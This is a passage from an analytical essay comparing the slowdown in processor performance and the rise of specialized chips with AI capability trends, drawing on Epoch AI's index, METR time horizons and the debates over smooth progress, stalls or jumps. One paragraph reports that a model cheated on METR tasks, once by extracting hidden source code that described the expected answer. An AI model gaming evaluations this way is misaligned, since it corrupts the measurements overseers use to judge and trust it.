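| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The slowdown therefore made specialized chips attractive even if they were no better than before, which helps explain why they stayed rare in the 1990s and spread in the 2010s. The exact numbers are less certain because the 8 percent figure comes from the official price index, which economists dispute.

Some users cannot switch to specialized chips because their calculations gain little from them. Others, such as scientists with unusual problems, need too few chips to justify the cost of a design. A third group consists of many small users who together need enough chips but cannot easily organize a joint order. Cloud companies can help this third group by paying for a design and renting out the chips.

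Benchmarks support part of this argument. Speed scores for single programs now rise slowly by historical standards. But throughput in large general-purpose servers has kept growing quickly, so users with many independent tasks have seen much larger gains, even without specialized chips.

The financing argument looks weaker now than when the article appeared. Thompson and Spanuth noted that the cost of a leading-edge factory had risen 11 percent a year for 25 years, and that the number of companies with one had fallen from 25 to 4 in little more than a decade. They calculated that if the trends continued, the market could support only one such manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. But spending on AI chips has soared, and these chips come from the same kind of factory as advanced general processors. That spending now helps pay for manufacturing technology that general processors also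 use, though AI buyers also compete for the factories' output.

### When specialization runs out

A custom design removes waste, and there is only so much waste to remove. Fuchs and Wentzlaff measured how much of the progress in specialized chips came from design by defining:

specialization return = total gain / gain from better transistors

"The Accelerator Wall" estimates the gain from better transistors with a model based on the specifications of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The specialist blog Computer Architecture Today argues that comparing chips without accounting for this gain is misleading.

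Design had contributed little to performance gains in mature fields. Frame rates in computer games rose 13- to 16-fold across GPU generations, but the specialization return was only 1.0 to 1.6. Custom video-decoding chips became up to 64 times as fast, yet the fastest used its transistors no better than the first. Neural networks on FPGAs were an exception, with specialization returns of up to 6. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being young and expected these returns to level off as well.

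They then estimated how much improvement was left if transistors stopped shrinking at 5 nanometers, which forecasters at the time expected to be the last generation. The lower figures assume diminishing returns from better transistors, and the higher ones assume that performance rises in proportion:

| Use | Remaining gain in speed | Remaining gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Video decoding, custom chips | 3–130 times | 1.2–14 times |
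| Computer games, GPUs | 1.4–2.5 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Image-recognition networks, FPGAs | 2.1–3.4 times | 2.7–3.5 times |
| Bitcoin mining, custom chips | 2–20 times | 1.4–5 times |

The paper gives no date for the wall. But if speed improved by 50 percent a year, the remaining gain for neural networks would last only two to three years. The range for video decoding is too wide to be of much use.

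Transistors have kept shrinking past 5 nanometers, but the benefits have become smaller. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving from 5 to 3 nanometers reduces a circuit's area by 36 percent and its delay by 12 percent, but leaves its power unchanged and lowers the cost of a transistor by only 4 percent.

The article also models how much AI chips gain from smaller transistors alone. Suppose a language model spends 64 percent of its running time on arithmetic, 26 percent waiting for data from memory, and 10 percent on other delays. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometers could make the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast and shorten the other delays by a factor of about 2.6. Memory speed stays fixed in the model, because faster memory doesn't require smaller transistors on the main chip. The total gain is:

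1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9 times

The traditional expectation for three generations of shrinking is 8 times. Memory causes most of the shortfall, as it did for the first TPU.

Chip design for AI has continued to improve. By Epoch AI's measure, the peak speed of Nvidia's best chip rose about 200-fold from 2016 to 2025, while the density of transistors rose only about fivefold between the 16- and 5-nanometer generations. Larger chips, higher power and faster clocks explain some of the difference, and circuits for low-precision matrix arithmetic explain much of the rest. Real programs speed up less than the peak figure. *Defying Moore* argues that design still has room to improve, since its modeled 12-nanometer chip outperforms Nvidia's 7-nanometer A100 and 5-nanometer H100 on AI tasks, though a model is weaker evidence than tests of a finished chip.

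Lower precision cannot provide such gains for much longer. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and two more would leave each number with a single bit.

Chips that combine many accelerators face a different limit, because each accelerator takes up area even when idle. *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (2026) proposes making accelerators somewhat more general, so that one block of circuits can serve several purposes. This would save area and help chips stay useful for longer, now that customers replace them less often.

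## AI progress measured before and after the turn to reasoning training

The computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but that rate doesn't measure how much the models improved. When developers added reasoning training in late 2024, many observers concluded that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. They often conflated the claim that pretraining computation was growing more slowly with the claim that each increase now improved models less. The evidence for slower growth is much stronger than the evidence for smaller gains.

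### What slowed in pretraining

By January 2025, the press had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were unhappy with their latest large models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, summarized these reports and the usual explanation, a shortage of training text. One estimate put the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens (short pieces of words), and leading models were already using around 15 trillion.

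GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm the problem. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found this very large model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before, but GPT-5, released that August, used less for pretraining than GPT-4.5.

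But GPT-4.5 was not a full generation's increase either. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to pretrain and GPT-4.5 perhaps 3 × 10^26, or 15 times as many. Pretraining gains have tended to follow the logarithm of computation, so GPT-4.5 should have brought this share of a normal generation's gain:

log(15) / log(100) = 0.59

Some estimates put the increase at only tenfold, which gives one half. People who expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have been disappointed even if returns had not changed.

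Transformer gave two reasons to think growth in pretraining was only delayed. One was a shortage of chips. By You's estimates, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 operations, the next full step, would have tied up about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. The other was that reasoning training offered similar gains for a tiny fraction of the cost, so developers had little reason to pay for a giant pretraining run until they had used up the cheaper option. You's forecast was that the first run of 10^27 operations would come in 2027.

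The philosopher Toby Ord is less hopeful. He accepts that the laws relating computation to prediction accuracy may still hold, but argues that pretraining computation for leading models, which used to grow more than tenfold a year, now grows less than threefold. He also argues that a tenfold increase brings less practical benefit than it once did, possibly because developers have already used the best text. He calls this at least a temporary slump. Developers still pretrain new models. According to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next leading model by six weeks, to January 2027.

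### An index built from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor guide to progress over several years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by merging many benchmarks into one scale. It builds on item response theory, which testing agencies use to compare students who sat different exams. For a single question, the usual formula is:

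chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all known scores, using models tested on both old and new benchmarks to put them on a common scale. It then sets the units by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5.

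Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the scores of record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5, and another to the scores of record-setting reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The best score rose by 6 points a year on the first line and 14 points a year on the second.

GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on this index, about 2 points above the trend line for models without reasoning training, which equals four months of progress at the old rate. But OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released ten weeks earlier, had scored 142.7. On this measure, pretrained models kept improving at their usual pace, and GPT-4.5 disappointed because reasoning training was producing faster gains and had already produced a higher-scoring model.

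### A kink, a jump, or both

The two lines do not meet. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the newer line stood at 137.3 and the older one at 132.6. Dividing the gap by the older line's annual rise, 6.4 points before rounding, gives the size of the jump:

(137.3 − 132.6) / 6.4 = 0.73 years, or about 9 months

By AI Impacts' standard, a moderate discontinuity would be a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, or 64 points. To meet that standard, a model would have had to score about 197 in September 2024, and none has come close to that score since.

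In an earlier analysis, with data from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a single line with one bend and no gap. The best bend was in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model:

| | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the bend | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the bend | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speedup | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 |
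| Date of the bend | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The whole range of dates falls before September 2024, which seems to rule out reasoning training as the cause. But a line that may not jump has to bend early in order to reach the higher scores in time. If one extends the reasoning line backwards, it crosses the older line here:

4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years before September 2024

That is around February 2024. A jump and a change in slope in September therefore look much like an earlier change in slope without a jump, and a dozen or two record-setting models are too few to tell the two apart with confidence.

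Still, part of the acceleration probably came before reasoning training. The best score barely rose for almost a year after GPT-4, from 126.2 to 126.5 by February 2024. Over the next twelve months, models without reasoning training gained 11 points, nearly as much per year as reasoning models did later. Each of these scores is uncertain by several points. GPT-4 may also have been unusually advanced for its time, which would make progress look slower than it was in the following year and faster in the year after that.

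Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful test so far. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve, when fitted only to earlier models, predicted later ones. Two separate lines, with a one-time jump between them and growth two to three times as fast afterward, best described the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (a measure based on how long tasks take people) and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, rose along a single straight line.

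### The scores of late 2026

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on November 9, 2026. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The reasoning line was at about 168 for that date, so Fable 5.2 was 6 points, or five months, ahead of it. The score was at the very top of the range in which Epoch AI expected 90 percent of new records to fall. Bogaart and her colleagues cautioned that it was a single data point.

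If the older trend had continued, the best model in November 2026 would have scored about 146. The actual best score was 28 points higher, a gap equal to 4.3 years of progress at the old rate. Most of that gap built up gradually over two years of faster growth. Similarly, single-thread performance ended up far below its old trend because growth slowed, without a sudden drop.

The scores change slightly as Epoch AI updates the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 overall, 3 points below its November score. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method that month to get better estimates of uncertainty, as Barry (2026) explained in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. Revisions of this size matter for deciding which model leads,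 but they are too small to erase the change in slope.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in units that are easier to picture. It hires professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of this kind:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^b)

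Task length is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is one half when the task length equals the horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their coauthors introduced the measure. They found that the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again:

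| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 a year, and a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. Growth therefore sped up sharply, though the choice of tasks accounts for some of the difference between the columns. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which makes the trend steeper even though the models themselves did not change.

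Despite the faster growth, no reasoning model produced a large jump. The table below applies AI Impacts' method to horizons from METR's original tasks, as Epoch AI lists them, with a doubling every seven months as the earlier trend:

| Model | Horizon (minutes) | Previous record (minutes) | Months needed at the old rate | Months that passed | Lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 22.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 | −1.0 |
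| o1, December 2024 | 39.2 | 29.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| o3, April 2025 | 91.3 | 56.1 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 288.9 | 161.8 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 5.7 |

The calculation for o3, for example, is log2(91.3/56.1) × 7 = 4.9 months. The first reasoning model on the list was slightly behind schedule. The largest lead, for Opus 4.5, is less than half a year, but the model's plausible range runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so the true lead could be anywhere from zero to about 20 months.

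ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, came to a similar view in August 2025. He had thought that a great expansion of reinforcement learning might bring a horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's was a little over two. He judged that progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps.

### Why the newest horizons are uncertain

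METR has few tasks hard enough for the latest models. The enlarged set contains 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them, and the times for the rest are estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours from this set are unreliable. Statistical choices also matter, but less. METR (2026) estimated in March that capping tasks at eight hours would lower the 50 percent horizon by 10 to 15 percent.

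Cheating also makes the newest results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing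 the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. METR may have introduced such an error by hiring stronger professionals for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for it.

METR published a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks on November 20, 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from 50 minutes in early 2025, it would have been just under seven hours by then, and would have taken about 18 months more to reach a 40-hour week. The 50-minute and 40-hour figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

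### Sharp rises on single tests

Scores on some individual benchmarks rose much more abruptly than either of these measures. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, went from 2 to 25 percent. That rise cannot be expressed in years of earlier progress, because the benchmark was new and earlier models had solved almost none of its problems.

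A better comparison is between two Anthropic models, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had it and was released four months later. The newer model scored 49 percentage points higher on a practice version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It scored 7.5 points higher on the Capabilities Index, a gain that would have taken 14 months at the old rate, so it was 10 months ahead of schedule. On METR's original tasks, its horizon was 56 minutes, compared with 30 for the older model, which puts it only about 2 months ahead. The apparent effect of reasoning training therefore ranges from very large to almost none, depending on the test.

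Reasoning training helps most with problems that have a checkable answer, which partly explains the gap. The shape of a test score also exaggerates sudden change. Take the formula for a single question, with a set to 1 and difficulty set to 0, and let ability rise in equal steps:

| Ability | Chance of a correct answer | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | – |
| −1 | 27% | 22 points |
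| 1 | 73% | 46 points |
| 3 | 95% | 22 points |

When models improve steadily, their scores on a benchmark of about equally hard questions rise fastest in the middle of the range. An index combines benchmarks of widely varying difficulty, so a rapid rise on one has less effect. That rise is still a real gain for someone who needs a model for exactly the kind of problem in the test.

### Other explanations for the faster growth

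The measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have concentrated on these subjects partly because reasoning training needs answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's researchers warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. WeirdML fits this concern because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

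METR's November tests included work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Epoch AI found something similar when it tried models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described a trial of six models on 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the Capabilities Index in November, and neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. These results show the level of ability, but they don't show whether judgment is improving faster or slower than before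 2024, because nobody ran the same tests then.

Release dates also make gradual progress appear as steps. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, three days after it released o1, but didn't release o3 to the public until April. If the December version was already as capable as the final one, dating o3 by its announcement would raise its lead on METR's tasks from 3 months to more than 8. Companies have also released models more often, which gives recent years more points on the graph. Epoch AI tested whether this affected its results by filling in the best score for every day between releases, and its main conclusions held.

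A more basic objection is that a rise from 130 to 140 on the Capabilities Index may not be as large an improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. *General capability*, an essay posted in August 2026, compares the index to IQ, where the statistical model determines how far apart two scores are. The essay adds that benchmark makers choose tests partly based on what current models can do, so the index and METR's horizon may share a distortion rather than confirm each other.

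Stretching a scale smoothly can turn steady acceleration into a straight line, but it cannot remove a sudden jump or a sharp corner. Smoothly accelerating curves fit Epoch AI's data almost as well as two separate lines, so the objection has some force. It matters less for the finding that the jumps are small, because that calculation compares scores that are close together on the scale.

### Ord's case about reasoning training

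Reasoning models also use far more computation for each answer, and Ord argues that this accounts for most of their advantage. In October 2025 he compared the same two Claude models, on the assumption that the older one was the starting point for the newer. Reasoning training can raise scores in two ways: the model may do better with an answer of the same length, or it may learn to make use of a much longer one. Ord drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model fell below it:

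| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems in MATH, a competition benchmark | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Improving scores through longer answers quickly becomes expensive. On the MATH problems, a 28-point gain took up to 30 times as many tokens, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase. Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, longer answers add to the cost of every query. If AI chips keep gaining 49 percent a year in performance per dollar, hardware improvements alone would take more than eight years to offset the cost of using 30 times as many tokens.

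Ord also thinks the easy growth in reasoning training is temporary, because it began as a very small part of total training computation. If reasoning training takes 1 percent as much computation as pretraining, a developer can increase it a hundredfold and only double the computation for the whole run. After that, each further increase takes as much computation as the same proportional increase in pretraining.

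Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited the gains about equally to training and to longer thinking. They pointed out that reasoning models beat their predecessors even with the long thinking turned off. Ord replied that in this mode the model still wrote answers about twice as long as the older model's, so part of the gain attributed to training also came from longer answers.

How much of the gain is credited to reasoning training and how much to longer answers depends partly on how the gains are counted. Ord himself says the training teaches a model to use a long answer productively, so the extra tokens would have helped much less without it. His figures are better evidence about cost than about importance. They also come from a single pair of models, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test on later ones because companies rarely release a model both before and after reasoning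 training.

*Slowdown After 2028* raises a related doubt, that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities a pretrained model already has. It cites an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Models with reasoning training did better when given a few attempts, but those without it overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. If that result held in general, pretraining would limit what reasoning training could add. The essay treated this as open in 2025 because developers had only begun to expand reasoning training.

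Other writers accept much of Ord's case about reasoning training but reject his view of pretraining. One replied that reasoning training is a one-time boost, lasting from about 2025 to 2027, and that pretraining will matter more again once larger data centers open.

### What happened in 2026

Several of these arguments implied that growth would soon slow. Epoch AI's researchers thought in late 2025 that spending on the later stages of training could keep growing at the same pace for little more than another year. Some forecasters expected METR's time horizon to return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reasoning training took a large share of computation.

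No such slowdown had appeared by November 2026. From o3 in April 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record on the Capabilities Index rose by 13 points a year, about the same as the average since 2024. Fable 5.2 then scored above the trend. In January 2026, Cotra's central forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours.

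These results count against the prediction of an early slowdown, but not against Ord's claim about where the gains come from. Developers expanded pretraining, reasoning training and the length of answers at the same time, and public scores measure only the combined effect. An improvement counts the same on the index whether the model used ten times as many tokens or no more than before.

AI's help with research is a more recent influence that may make the causes of progress even harder to separate. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought this help probably explained much of the increase, though it had no decisive evidence. If that is right, part of the growth in 2026 came from AI speeding up work on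 every method at once, and the index's trend could stay steady even while returns to reasoning training fell.

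## Whether the processor case is a sound guide to AI

Growth in single-thread processor performance fell by about half or more, on most estimates, after manufacturers turned to multicore chips, whereas growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index has roughly doubled since AI developers turned to reasoning training. The comparison could still be useful, because processor throughput kept growing quickly for a decade after clock speeds stalled, and only two years have passed since the turn to reasoning training.

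People who compare AI with older technologies disagree about whether to expect smooth succession, a stall or sudden jumps. Only some of them discuss processors, while the rest argue in general terms or from examples such as aircraft and nuclear reactors.

### The argument for smooth succession

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis use the processor record directly. They start with how people adopt a technology. Each user persuades others, so the number of users grows exponentially until few people are left to persuade:

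new users per year = rate of persuasion × current users × share of people who have not adopted

The result is an S-curve, which climbs faster and faster up to an inflection point, then slows and flattens. Denning and Lewis argue that companies keep growth exponential by moving to a new technology when the old one nears its inflection point. One of their examples is the move from Dennard scaling to multicore chips, which let cloud data centers and supercomputers reach high speeds by working in parallel.

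They add that growth has to continue in chips, in complete computer systems and in the number of users, or the slowest of these becomes a bottleneck. Many single programs hit this kind of bottleneck after 2004 because they could not use the extra cores. The model also explains why companies want a new technology, but not why one would be available when they need it.

Ray Kurzweil's chart of computation per dollar starts in 1900 and covers five families of technology. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, added a 2023 graphics card to the chart and found it close to the old curve. The doubling time on that curve keeps shrinking and had reached 0.93 years by 2023, while studies of recent hardware find doubling times of two to three years. The essay attributed the difference to those studies covering only GPUs, which it considered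 one S-curve among several. It projected that computation per dollar would improve about a thousandfold by 2030, compared with tenfold if growth stayed at the recent rate.

A former chip designer replied with figures that suggest the opposite. A hundredfold improvement took 6 years up to 2003, 9 years up to 2012, and 11 years up to 2023, or annual growth of 115, 67, and 52 percent. Epoch AI's figure for AI chips since 2023, 49 percent a year, would give a factor of 16 over seven years, much closer to tenfold than to a thousandfold.

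Paul Christiano's case for gradual progress is more general. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have large effects. Companies compete to make AI useful, so they are unlikely to leave a big, easy improvement unused for long. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

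Another version of the argument is that progress continues but has to be measured differently. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2024) noted that passenger planes have become cheaper, safer and more efficient since the 1960s, though hardly faster, and suggested that AI might change in a similar way. *Scaling Laws and Likely Limits to AI* applies this to chips. Buyers never wanted dense transistors for their own sake, so when density ran into limits, engineers could still improve energy use and cost. AI developers likewise want useful systems, not high test scores. The argument works for buyers if the new measure captures what they want. But some buyers needed a single sequential program to run faster, and more cores did not do that.

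### The argument for a stall

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, gave clock speed and aircraft speed as their two examples of trends that stopped with little warning. They wrote that chipmakers simply decided to stop competing on clock speed, which leaves out the problem of heat. Their main point, that a trend line gives no sign that it is about to flatten, holds up better. The chip industry was still raising the clock speed forecasts in its own roadmap in 2003.

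In the trade-press article *A Bitter Lesson*, Edwards compares the same stall with the growth of transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. He quotes Gordon Moore's reminder to engineers that "no exponential is forever".

A new method can do very well without restoring growth in what the old one improved. The twenty years after the stall support this view better than the stall itself does. The industry had enormous revenue, many engineers, and successor designs already on sale, yet single-thread performance never went back to growing by 50 percent a year.

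Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turned the idea of a stall into a model of METR's time horizon. They don't use the processor case. Their formula multiplies two technologies:

horizon = c × base ability × (1 + g × reasoning ability)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time, and c and g are constants. Because the two abilities multiply, reasoning can keep the total growing fast while base ability flattens, and the total looks exponential until growth slows on the last S-curve. Ge and his colleagues fitted the model to 15 leading AI models and estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. After that, only a new breakthrough could sustain the growth.

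They also fitted a single S-curve, which reached its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, in June 2025. The best horizons around then were between about 90 minutes and a little over two hours, so the fit implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 but missing from their data, already had a horizon of 4.8 hours. By November 2026 METR was reporting 40 hours.

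The single curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues had chosen their curve to minimize that error, which depends mostly on the few models with the longest horizons, whereas METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two weren't directly comparable, and said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible.

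Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made their forecast his leading example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential ends. The record for airspeed rose through three or four generations of engines, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers an hour because no government or company wanted to pay for the next. His complaint is that forecasters tend to put the bend at the moment they happen to be writing, as they did year after year with solar power. For a process nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, which says that a trend will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the form he uses:

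chance that the trend ends within t years = t / (age of the trend + t)

AI scaling was about seven years old in 2026, so the rule gives it a 2/(7 + 2), or 22 percent, chance of ending within two years. The same rule would have given Dennard scaling, about 30 years old in 2004, a 6 percent chance of ending within two years. Engineers who had watched leakage and heat rise had good reason to put the chance much higher. Alexander also prefers such detailed understanding to the rule where it exists.

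### The argument for jumps

Processor performance did jump where the work suited a new method, as with software rewrites and custom Bitcoin chips, but people who expect sudden AI progress rarely cite these examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusts smooth curves for more general reasons. In a 2021 exchange, he and Christiano disagreed about whether a slightly worse version of a powerful AI would have nearly as much effect. Yudkowsky pointed out that the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction did have a predecessor that almost worked, but only an hour earlier, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80 percent slower than the Flyer. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at Go, used mostly familiar techniques and still broke the trend in Go ability. He argued that a historian can always find some quantity that changed gradually, but that it may not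 be the one that mattered.

Christiano answered that jumps happen when easy improvements have been left unused. He argued that human abilities leapt ahead of chimpanzees' because evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. AI companies, however, do select for usefulness. The processor record fits this account fairly well. Neural networks gained suddenly when researchers first adapted their programs to GPUs, which were designed for graphics. Once manufacturers were designing chips for AI, progress between generations became more ordinary.

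In *Foom and Doom 1*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes concedes that technologies with very large profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years earlier. But he lists a few inventions that came late, including wheeled suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. These examples show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but not how often this happens in a field with as much money and competition as AI.

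### Whether a successor was ready

When clock speeds stalled, IBM was already selling dual-core processors. AI developers also had an alternative available in 2024. They had known for years that models do better when they write out their reasoning, and OpenAI released its first model trained to do this five months before GPT-4.5, which disappointed people who had expected more from pretraining.

The successor to reasoning training is harder to name. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery", which suggests that he saw no obvious next step. Alexander is more confident. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he predicts that if scaling stalled, laboratories would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, and growth would then resume from where it left off at the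 same rate.

Alexander also uses Lindy's law to estimate the wait for a new idea as important as the transformer, which was nine years old when he wrote. The law gives a 25 percent chance that one arrives within three years and a 50 percent chance that it takes more than nine. If current methods stopped working soon and existing proposals failed, a long stall would be consistent with his own figures.

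Processors had a successor ready in multicore chips, but these did little to speed up single programs. Reasoning training has done better as a successor, since it raised scores on the same index on which earlier models had improved, though the next method may not do the same.

Alexander's argument also gives a reason to expect jumps. The transformer took five years to reach a mass audience as ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to build larger systems. Those systems now exist, so a company could apply enormous computing power to a promising new method almost at once. Researchers had a similar stock of unused capacity in GPUs in 2007.

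### Whether the foundation kept improving

Transistor counts kept rising after 2004, so each new design could use more transistors. But growth in integer throughput fell by about half after 2015, as Intel took longer to reach each manufacturing generation. Other causes may have contributed, but this second slowdown suggests that changing methods works best while the underlying technology is still improving.

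The New York Times has compared METR's graph of AI time horizons to Moore's law, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the measure. The comparison is a little misleading because Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors, which are components of a computer, while METR measures what a finished system can do. Single-thread performance is a closer counterpart, and its growth slowed while Moore's law continued.

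The computation available for training is AI's equivalent of transistor counts, and it has grown faster than transistor counts ever did. Its growth is less secure, though, because higher spending accounts for almost four fifths of the increase since 2020, measured on a logarithmic scale. Hennessy's lecture slides, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), put growth in AI's demand for computation at fourfold a year, about twice the rate for GPUs. Hennessy considers it unlikely that scaling existing models alone will produce general human-level AI.

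The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that time horizons, training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and AI companies' revenue were all growing about tenfold a year. The match may be a coincidence, but if revenue pays for the computation that lengthens the horizons, a year of weak sales could slow all three. Processor makers also depended on sales, but they did not need revenue to grow tenfold every year to stay on trend.

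### Whether money can fill the gap

Buyers whose work could run in parallel could make up for slower chips by installing more of them. AI developers have also spent more, but their models' test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of computation, so extra spending does less to make up for shrinking pretraining gains.

Suppose each tenfold increase in computation raises a score by 10 points, and computation grows fivefold a year. The score then rises by:

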